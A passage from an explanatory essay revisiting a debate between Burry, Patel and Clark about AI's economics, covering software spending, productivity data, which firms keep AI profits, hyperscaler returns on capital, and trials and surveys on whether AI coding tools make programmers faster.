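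Some older products may still be losing ground. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that shares of software companies with sales growth above 20% had risen during the year, while shares of the rest had fallen. Adobe and Salesforce, two of the biggest sellers of per-user software, were growing by less than 10%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that companies that make AI models already accounted for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

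So far AI seems to have added more to software spending than it has replaced. That could change, because businesses often sign software contracts for a year or more and can't switch as soon as something cheaper appears. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told readers of Sunil's publication to expect the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat.

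### Productivity in the whole economy

Burry called it "debatable" whether AI would raise productivity enough, and it still is. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but it only matches the average since 1947.

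A single quarter of productivity growth is a poor guide to the trend. Productivity grew at annual rates of 0.8% in the first quarter, 1.4% in the second and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government will probably revise the 3.6% upward, because it has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

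Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that businesses were producing more with almost the same hours of work, and named AI as one possible cause. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also found that most companies used AI lightly or not at all. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

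AI's likely effect would be hard to see in productivity data. The two largest labs' annualized revenue of $130–150 billion is at most half a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. If customers got twice as much value as they paid for, the gain would be about half a percent of GDP. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by more than that between quarters. It was about 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.9% in the third.

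## Which companies, if any, will keep the profits?

AI could make the whole economy more productive without making the companies that pay for it any richer. In the debate, Burry said that profits go to companies with a lasting advantage in price, cost or distribution that competitors can't copy. He doubted that spending on AI would give any company such an advantage, and told a story about Warren Buffett to explain why.

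### The escalator

Burry wrote that "most AI implementation will play out" the way escalators did for Buffett's department store in Baltimore. When the store across the street put one in, Buffett had to put one in too, and neither store gained from the expense.

Buffett's store was Hochschild Kohn, which he and his partner Charlie Munger bought in 1966, according to Center Maryland's *What Warren Buffett learned when he bought into Baltimore* (2024). Their friend Sandy Gottesman, whose wife's family owned the store, had suggested the purchase (Financial History, 2023).

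Kollmeyer connects the story with Buffett's 1989 letter to shareholders, where Buffett listed the store among his mistakes. He had bought it cheaply and the managers were good, but three years later he felt lucky to sell it for about what he had paid. He concluded that a low price can't rescue a bad business. He doesn't mention an escalator in the letter.

Buffett's 1985 letter, which explained why he had closed Berkshire Hathaway's textile mills, is closer to Burry's argument. Berkshire could buy new machines to cut costs, but competitors bought the same machines, and the savings went to customers as lower prices. He compared the mill owners to people at a parade who all stand on tiptoe, so no one sees any better.

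Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose two stores each make $10 million a year and an escalator costs $1 million a year. If only one store has an escalator, it takes $3 million of profit from the other. Buffett's store then makes:

| | Rival has no escalator | Rival has an escalator |
|---|---|---|
| Buffett doesn't install one | $10 million | $7 million |
| Buffett installs one | $12 million | $9 million |

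Whatever the rival does, Buffett makes $2 million more by installing the escalator. The rival faces the same choice, so both install one and each ends up with $9 million instead of $10 million. Shoppers use the escalators for free. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Buffett had good reason to buy the escalator, since he would have made only $7 million without it. Similarly, a company can be right to buy AI even if its profits don't rise as a result. If every competitor can buy the same improvement at the same price, customers get the benefit and no company's margin improves.

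Palantir told investors in November 2026 that its software would save McCarthy Building Companies, a construction firm, 30,000 hours a year, according to the automated transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If other builders can save as much, the people who pay for buildings will benefit most. Customers should welcome that, as Patel did. But suppliers who earn nothing will eventually stop investing, so customers can count on keeping existing AI, though not necessarily on getting better versions.

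Burry's escalator story fits businesses that use AI. It leaves out the escalator maker, which benefited from the rivalry by selling two escalators. Nvidia, the AI labs and the cloud companies are in the maker's position because they sell AI. Burry needs a separate reason to expect low profits from them, which is that they also have competitors.

### When the benefit doesn't all go to customers

A company can keep some of the benefit if the same improvement saves it more than its competitors. Suppose two insurers each spend $100 to process a claim. AI cuts this to $60 for one, but only to $80 for the other, because its records are disorganized. If customers need both insurers, the price has to cover the second insurer's $80 cost, and the first can keep the extra $20.

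Size can have the same effect. A $50 million AI system costs 50 cents a claim for an insurer that handles 100 million claims, and $5 a claim for one that handles 10 million. This is one reason to expect AI to favor large companies, although size matters less when a small company can rent the same model for a monthly fee.

Scarcity also lets sellers keep profits. In 2026 anyone who already owned H100 chips could charge high rents because newer chips were hard to get. A company that moves first can also keep extra profits for a while. In the example above, the first store to install an escalator earns an extra $2 million a year until its rival catches up, and it may earn enough in that time to pay for the escalator.

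### The AI labs

Patel was struck by how quickly AI labs lost their leads. He suspected that they were poaching one another's staff, hearing rumors of one another's methods and reverse-engineering one another's products.

Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in sales. OpenAI took in more in the first quarter of 2026, but by the third quarter Anthropic took in 70% more. Part of that gap comes from how each company counts sales through partners, but some customers evidently do switch providers.

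Burry thought Google might win in the end by being the cheapest. He pointed out that Google Search always cost so little to run that Google could afford to answer the 80% or more of searches that earn it nothing. Language models are expensive to run, so a company that loses money on each free answer loses more as it becomes more popular. If the models are all about equally good, customers will choose on price, and the company with the lowest costs will be the only one making much money.

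Morgan Stanley's estimates support the part about Google. Li Jia's *With tech giants spending so much, is the return on AI investment any good?*, a Wallstreetcn report on those estimates, gives an annual return on capital of up to 46% for a company that sells access to its own models on its own equipment, and about 25% for one that sells models but rents the equipment. Even 25% seems high compared with the results of Anthropic, which rents most of its computing and roughly broke even in the third quarter.

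Google also earns money when a rival does well. Its cloud revenue rose 103% in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, while Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Amazon's AWS 39%, according to Huxiu's *AI has taken the Magnificent Seven hostage* (2026). This fits Burry's remark that Google was winning developers from the other two. But some of Google's cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, which has promised to spend $121.3 billion on it.

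So far, though, the best models are not a commodity. In a commodity market, the price falls close to the cost of producing one more unit, but Anthropic apparently charges its customers several times what it costs to serve them.

Patel argued that labs can charge high prices only while progress is fast, because no product can sell for more than it costs to replace. Suppose a lab's new model saves a law firm $100 on each contract, while an older model saves it $60 and costs $10 to use. The older model would leave the firm $50 ahead after paying for it, so the lab can charge up to $50 for the new one. Once a competitor offers an equally good model for $10, the lab can't charge more than $10 either, unless it builds a better one.

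This makes a lab's profit depend on a lead it has to keep renewing at great expense. Patel added that many of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models do more computing on each question. If each further improvement requires several times as much computing, running the best model also gets more expensive, and low costs matter more, as Burry said.

Patel also asked why the race between the labs was closer than ever if AI tools were making their own programmers far more productive, as Clark suggested. He wrote that either labs can't gain a lasting lead by using their own tools, or "the productivity gains from AI are smaller than they appear".

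The first answer is enough to explain the close race, even if the gains are large. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and AI tools make both of them 50% faster. The second lab now needs only four months to reach the first lab's current position, so the lead shrinks from six months to four. To pull away, a lab needs tools that its competitors lack. Anthropic sells its coding agent to the public, and OpenAI and Google have their own, so these tools don't put any of the three ahead. Patel left open whether AI that improves itself would be different.

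### Nvidia and the chips that might replace it

Nvidia was the clearest winner of the boom in 2026. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. That profit is more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together took in from customers in their third quarter.

Burry called Nvidia lucky because, he said, neither it nor Palantir "had designed a product for AI" when the boom started. This is true of Palantir if the boom started with ChatGPT, but it isn't true of Nvidia. In May 2017, a month before *Attention Is All You Need* came out, Nvidia announced a chip with circuits designed for neural networks.

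Burry expects small language models and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) to replace Nvidia's chips in most uses. An ASIC is a chip built for one kind of work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) can run many kinds of program, but this flexibility takes up circuits and electricity that a given AI model may not need. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known ASICs for AI.

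Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told Yicai in March 2026 that a chip designed around a single model would be efficient but would fix that model's design in silicon, so programmers couldn't later find better ways to run it. This is a good objection to an ASIC that specialized, but a TPU can run many different neural networks, including Google's and Anthropic's models.

The usual market-share figure is misleading here because it covers only GPUs and leaves out ASICs, the chips Burry had in mind. Yicai cites an estimate by Futurum that Nvidia has 95% of the market for data-center GPUs, while its rival AMD has about 4.5%. Nvidia could keep that share even if customers moved to ASICs.

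Morgan Stanley's figures are a better test. According to Li Jia, the bank estimates that custom chips (ASICs) provided 34% of the computing capacity added in 2025 and will provide 66% by 2028, mostly because of Google and Amazon. If the bank is right, ASICs will provide most of the new capacity, at least at the largest cloud companies, and Burry will again have been right but early.

Even then, Nvidia could keep growing. Nvidia and AMD's combined share of new capacity would fall from 66% to 34%, so total additions would have to roughly double for the two companies to sell as much as before. Morgan Stanley expects the four hyperscalers to spend about three and a half times as much on data centers in 2028 as in 2025. That forecast may be too high, since the bank's figure for 2026 ($917 billion) is well above what the companies plan to spend, but additions could still double if spending grew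 much less than the bank expects.

Profit margins should show whether customers have a good alternative. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Data center revenue rose 110%, and *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the company expected total revenue of nearly $130 billion in the next quarter. Competitors hadn't forced Nvidia to cut its prices by then, partly because chips were in short supply.

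A margin like that also gives customers a strong reason to look elsewhere. Of every $100 billion they pay Nvidia, about $75 billion is gross profit. CUDA ties many customers to Nvidia's chips because they would have to rewrite their programs to leave. Rewriting them can cost a small company more than it would save by switching. Nvidia has a weaker hold on its biggest customers, such as Google and Microsoft, because they spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and a team of engineers to rewrite software costs little by comparison.

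Nvidia's hyperscaler customers have been developing their own chips. Yicai reports that Google introduced four TPUs in 2026 and has almost 100 outside customers for them, and that Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of its own Maia chips from 2027. Nvidia's Colette Kress responded in August that there is a huge market beyond the hyperscalers, including governments, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses, which she said have no interest in designing chips.

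On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after press reports about his private life, and Kress took over temporarily. *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) quotes Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who predicted that buyers would become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still called Nvidia the clear leader.

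### Small models

A small language model needs less computing for each answer, and with further training on a narrow task it can do that task as well as a much larger model. An executive described two examples on Palantir's November call. L3Harris, a defense company, trained open models on its own data and in less than 48 hours had one that beat the leading model it had been using, at 95% lower cost. Nvidia trained its smallest open model to outperform its largest at one task.

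Palantir sells this kind of work and chose which customers to quote, and L3Harris's results were preliminary. But even a typical saving much smaller than 95% would matter. Such savings would hurt the AI labs first, because a customer who trains an open model stops paying them for that task.

The effect on Nvidia is less clear. Its small model can now be retrained on a single GPU in a couple of hours, which creates very little demand for chips. But Nvidia sells the GPU as well as making the model, and small models reduce its sales only if customers don't use the savings to run many more of them.

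### Palantir and the cost of paying people in shares

Palantir makes software that connects an organization's data and lets its staff, and increasingly AI models, act on it. Burry, who had bet against its shares, wrote that the company had "virtually no earnings after stock-based compensation".

This was wrong on the ordinary reading. American accounting rules require companies to subtract the cost of share-based pay before they report a profit. In the last quarter Palantir reported before the debate, it earned about $476 million on revenue of $1.18 billion. A year later, revenue was up 96% to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*) and profit was $1.128 billion (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises*).

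Burry's "all-in cost" is broader. Suppose a company promises an employee 1,000 shares when the price is $20, and records an expense of $20,000. By the time the employee receives the shares, the price is $150. If the company then buys back 1,000 shares to keep other shareholders' stakes from shrinking, it pays $150,000. The additional $130,000 never reduces its reported profit.

Burry applied this reasoning to Nvidia in November 2025. He calculated that since the start of 2018 the company had earned $205 billion and spent $112.5 billion buying back its own shares, yet it had slightly more shares outstanding than at the start. He counted the whole $112.5 billion as a cost of paying employees, and so claimed that share-based pay cuts Nvidia's profit by about half.

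Nvidia replied in its memo to analysts that it had spent $91 billion buying back shares. Burry had apparently added the taxes that the company paid in cash when employees received their shares. Nvidia also argued that buybacks and employee pay are separate matters, and that a later rise in the share price didn't mean the grants were excessive when it made them.

Burry had a reason to include the taxes, which Nvidia paid in cash as a result of paying employees in shares. But Nvidia is right about the main point. An employee who accepted $20,000 of shares was willing to do the work for $20,000, and the later gain came from owning the stock. Burry's figure is useful to a shareholder who wonders where the cash went, but it greatly overstates what the work cost.

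His "half" is also out of date. In the October 2026 quarter Nvidia spent $28.1 billion, or 43% of its profit, on buybacks and dividends, and dividends have nothing to do with employees' pay. Judging by earnings per share, the number of shares fell by about 1% over the year, so the buybacks more than replaced the shares that employees received.

It is harder to judge whether Palantir's advantage will last. Its executives talk of "commoditized cognition", the idea that AI models will become interchangeable and the money will go to whoever fits them into a customer's business. Burry also expects models to become a commodity, but he thinks competitors can copy what Palantir does. Palantir's largest customers are not leaving yet. The top 20 paid it an average of $146 million over the past year, 76% more than the year before.

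The total value of new contracts, however, rose only 6%, to $2.92 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026). That increase follows an exceptional quarter in which contracts had risen 151%, and a few big deals can move the figure a lot. But revenue can't keep doubling for long if new contracts barely grow.

### How a company can grow and lose value

Burry's favorite measure of a business is return on invested capital (ROIC), which is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested in it. *Beyond the Numbers* (LPL, 2026) gives the usual rule that an investment adds value if its ROIC is higher than its cost of capital, which is the return lenders and shareholders could expect elsewhere at similar risk.

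Take a software company with $100 billion of capital and a profit of $30 billion. Its investors require 10% a year. It puts another $100 billion into data centers, which earn either 5% or 15%:

| | Before | New investment earns 5% | New investment earns 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Profit | $30 billion | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| ROIC | 30% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
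| Profit investors require | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit above that | $20 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |

If the new data centers return 5% a year, the company reports record profits but its shareholders are worse off, because the data centers bring in $5 billion a year and the same money would have earned $10 billion elsewhere. If they return 15%, the company's return on invested capital (ROIC) also falls, but shareholders are better off.

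Patel asked why ROIC should matter more than total profit. He would rather own a big business that can keep growing, he wrote, than a small one that "basically prints cash" but can't get any bigger. Burry answered that he had seen many companies grow by borrowing money to buy other companies. If the purchases earn less than the interest on the debt, the company eventually fails, as the telecoms company WorldCom did in 2002. (WorldCom had also committed an enormous accounting fraud, so it isn't a clean example.)

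Even without debt, Burry said, investors will pay a lower multiple of earnings for a company that puts its cash into poor projects. At 25 times its profit before the investment, the company in the table would be worth $750 billion. If the investment returns 5% and the multiple falls to 20, the company would be worth $700 billion, even though it earns more.

Buffett had told the managers of his textile mills much the same thing. According to Fortune's *How Warren Buffett built Berkshire Hathaway* (2020), he preferred earning 15% on $10 million to earning 5% on $100 million, adding that he had other places to put the money. The smaller business would earn $1.5 million instead of $5 million, but if he could earn 10% on the remaining $90 million, he would make $10.5 million in all.

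Patel is right if the hyperscalers keep finding investments that earn more than their cost of capital. Their returns started so high that their average ROIC could fall a long way while every new project was still worth doing. Burry is right that pointing to the size of the market isn't enough, because a company can lose money in a very large one. Their underlying disagreement is about what the new data centers will earn, which a company's average ROIC can't settle.

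### What has happened to the hyperscalers' returns

Burry wrote that ROIC was "heading down really fast" at the big technology companies and would keep falling through 2035. He was right about the direction. New Constructs' *The Worst Is Yet to Come for AI Winners and Losers* (2026) compares 2021 with 2025:

| Company | ROIC in 2021 | ROIC in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 28% |
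| Meta | 40% | 28% |
| Oracle | 23% | 10% |

Amazon was the exception. The other companies' profit per dollar of sales held fairly steady, but they needed more capital for each dollar of sales, as one would expect when software companies start building data centers.

Burry also wrote that the direction of ROIC predicts long-term trends in share prices better than anything else. But over the same four years, Alphabet's and Meta's shares roughly doubled while their ROIC fell. Burry might answer that four years is too short to test a claim about long-term trends.

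The return on new capital is closer to what he and Patel were arguing about. In *Big Tech Incremental ROIC Analysis*, beelicapital calculates that Alphabet earned 22.8% before tax on its additional capital in 2025, down from 75% in 2024. MarketWatch reported in early 2026, in *4 charts show why massive AI spending has started to weigh*, that Wells Fargo found the four hyperscalers' combined return on new capital had dropped from exceptional to about that of an average large American company.

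Meta's returns got worse in 2026. Its operating profit in the third quarter was 37% lower than a year earlier, and it had much more capital in the business, so its pre-tax return on capital must have fallen by more than 37%. One quarter can exaggerate a trend, and the other companies haven't yet published their full-year accounts. But the four companies were spending 84% more than a year earlier, and of the three large cloud businesses, only Google's grew faster than that.

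These figures make the investments look worse than they are, because a half-built data center counts as capital but earns nothing. beelicapital estimates that Alphabet used to take about nine months to put a construction project into use and now takes longer. If half of its new capital was still under construction, a return of 22.8% on all of it would mean a return of more than 45% on the half in use.

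Satya Nadella had told Patel that Microsoft would look to software to maintain its return on invested capital through the years of heavy spending. The idea is that better programs get more work out of the same chips. Burry wrote, "I cannot see it," and he thought even Nadella made it sound like a hope.

Morgan Stanley is much more optimistic than Burry. It estimates that a cloud company earns about 31% a year on its capital by renting out Nvidia's chips, slightly more than the 28% that Microsoft earned on all its capital in 2025. If new data centers earn that much, Microsoft's ROIC should stop falling once they are running. But the estimate is based on 2026 prices, when chips were scarce, and the return would drop quickly if rents fell.

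The bank also expects the growth in hyperscalers' spending to slow from about 60% in 2027 to about 12% in 2028. Sales could then catch up with the capital. For Burry's forecast to hold through 2035, either the companies have to keep increasing their spending faster than their sales, or the data centers have to earn less than expected after they open.

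## Do AI tools make programmers faster?

The new data centers will earn good returns only if AI is worth a lot to the people who use it, and programmers have been among its most enthusiastic users. In the debate, Patel wanted to know how much faster AI was making engineers at the labs. He and Clark compared a trial that found a slowdown, a survey that found a large gain, and a benchmark on which AI was improving very quickly.

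### The trial that found a slowdown

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran the trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

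Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't look more productive by splitting one job into two. There were 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

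| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small. The programmers' misjudgment of AI's effect is harder to dismiss. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but even after finishing the work, they wrongly believed AI had made them faster.

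Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result. They thought AI might speed programmers up a lot on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might do so even on projects like the ones they studied.

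### What Anthropic's staff said

Clark cited a survey in which, he said, the 60% of respondents who used Claude reported a 50% productivity boost. He misdescribed the 60%, which is a share of work rather than of people. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work on average. Anthropic rounds this to 60% elsewhere.

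The respondents put their average gain at 50%, up from the 20% they recalled for a year earlier. They worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. About half had answered open invitations on the company's messaging system. The rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

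One measured figure supports the claim that AI tools make programmers faster. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, they merged 67% more pull requests per day. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and pull requests vary in size.

The respondents also said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without it, which comes to about 16% of all their work. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, roughly 24 of those units would be tasks that wouldn't have been done without Claude. The other 126 would be the kind of work the engineer did before, an increase of about a quarter. The extra tasks have some value, but presumably less than the ones people were already choosing to do.

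### Time horizons

METR also times skilled people on software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When the debate came out, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

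Patel wrote that horizons were doubling every four to seven months. Seven months was METR's older estimate. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, which means doubling in less than four months.

Patel guessed that the trial was a better guide than the horizons to how much engineers at the labs were gaining from AI tools. He reasoned that much of their work has open-ended goals, such as making code easy to maintain, and that they have no quick way to check whether they have met them.

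### How all three can be right

An AI tool can help one programmer and slow another down on the same task. Suppose the tool succeeds half the time, and that prompting it and checking its work takes 40 minutes. If it fails, the programmer does the job by hand:

| | Newcomer to the code | Long-time maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time if the AI succeeds | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
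| Time if the AI fails | 280 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average with AI | 160 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Change | −33% | +17% |

METR's programmers were like the maintainer in this example. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a much larger trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. The average gain was 26%, but there too, senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues chose a task for 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster.

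The answer also depends on what counts as success. METR's researchers had early evidence that, on the projects used in the trial, AI agents could often get the core of a change working but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of those attempts would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but a maintainer would send them back.

Anthropic's staff could also choose which jobs to give Claude, and they said they kept design work and anything that needed a lot of background knowledge for themselves. That is close to the kind of work that went badly in METR's trial. But METR's programmers could also choose not to use the AI on tasks where it was allowed. They could hardly have ended up slower if they had known when it would help. They used it too often because they thought it was saving them time, and people who misjudge this will also give the wrong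 answer in a survey. Patel made that point in the debate, and Clark agreed.

### Would people adopt tools that slow them down?

Clark's best argument was that programmers were adopting AI tools at an unprecedented rate. He thought it would be "very unintuitive" if more and more of them were "enthusiastically making themselves less productive".

The trial is a direct counterexample, at least for a few months and 16 people. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. A programmer might sensibly accept a slightly slower day for a more pleasant one. (Clark wrote only that people must be seeing "some major subjective benefit", which is easier to defend.)

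Programmers don't always decide for themselves whether to use AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told all its staff that using AI was "a baseline expectation", according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. People also copy their colleagues. At Microsoft, the strongest predictor of whether engineers would try a new coding agent was how many people in their part of the organization already used it.

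So the popularity of coding tools is good evidence that programmers like them, but weak evidence that the tools make them faster. The evidence about speed is stronger when programmers give up money to keep using the tools, and METR next encountered programmers who did this.

### METR's second attempt

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that METR no longer trusted the method because too many programmers refused to do half their work without AI.

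The raw results had become more favorable to AI. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

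METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some programmers probably refused because of the lower pay. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

In November METR tried a design that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This large improvement between model generations comes from a single task with a very clear goal, and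 the design can't show how either group would have done without AI.

### More code, but how much more software?

Some 2026 studies covered far more people but didn't assign AI at random. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a similar tool from its subsidiary GitHub. They used data on colleagues who never tried the agents to estimate how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months.

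These engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% gain is on top of whatever those gave them. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools. The researchers also reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier and found no effect, so the adopters probably weren't already pulling ahead.

A merged pull request is only a step towards working software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) also measured completed work at 718 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks they completed and put into use didn't rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger.

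The extra code was delayed in review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Clark had described this problem in the debate, writing that if a lab produces ten times as much code but its review tools are only twice as good, "you aren't seeing a massive speedup".

Suppose a feature takes ten hours: four to write the code, two to review it and four to plan and test it. If AI halves the writing time but the code needs an extra hour of review, the total falls to nine hours. The company gets about 11% more features from the same hours of work, even though the programmer feels twice as fast when writing code.

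Quality may suffer too. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

Counting pull requests becomes even less reliable once managers make the count a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. An engineer can meet a target like that by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

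These results put the typical programmer's gain between Patel's guess and the Anthropic survey's figure. By 2026, coding agents were helping programmers write perhaps 20% to 30% more code, but their employers were getting a smaller increase in finished software, too small to measure reliably.

### Longer horizons and messier work

Time horizons kept growing. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, had predicted that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that estimate was far too low.

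The measurements were also getting worse. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that its set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, it also found that errors in timing the human testers could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

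Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check. But when the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In January, Patel had drawn the same distinction between work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

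*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It used an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. By that standard, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the horizons in real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

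Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. For the same models, the benchmark figure was 33 times as high for OpenAI's and 41 times as high for Google's. The comparison may still be too harsh, because people at work sometimes ask for tasks that nobody could do with the information given, and a few such requests make it much harder to reach 80%. Naam also estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability rather than METR's own measurements. But only very large errors could account for a 33-fold gap.

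### Did Clark's measurements appear?

Anthropic did publish some figures on its programmers' work in 2026, as Clark had hoped, but they don't settle the question.

In February Anthropic cited another staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged the survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic later published figures on how much code its staff produce. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explained why these figures don't measure how much faster the staff work. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of useful code requires a proportionate amount of that other work, then even instant coding could at most double their useful output. If the amount of code more than doubles, much of it is probably code that wasn't worth writing when coding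 took longer.

The most serious measurement came from METR, an organization outside Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mainly because of AI assistance. This estimate doesn't show how much faster each programmer works, because the models' improvement also depends on computing power and good ideas.

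Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison of how long its engineers take to do the same work with and without Claude.

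## Why had AI taken so few jobs, and has that changed?

If AI tools make programmers even somewhat faster, employers might need fewer of them, and perhaps fewer other people who work at computers. In the debate, Patel was surprised that this had hardly happened, even though AI had passed one common-sense test of general intelligence after another and could now solve difficult, open-ended coding and math problems.

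### More to a job than its tasks

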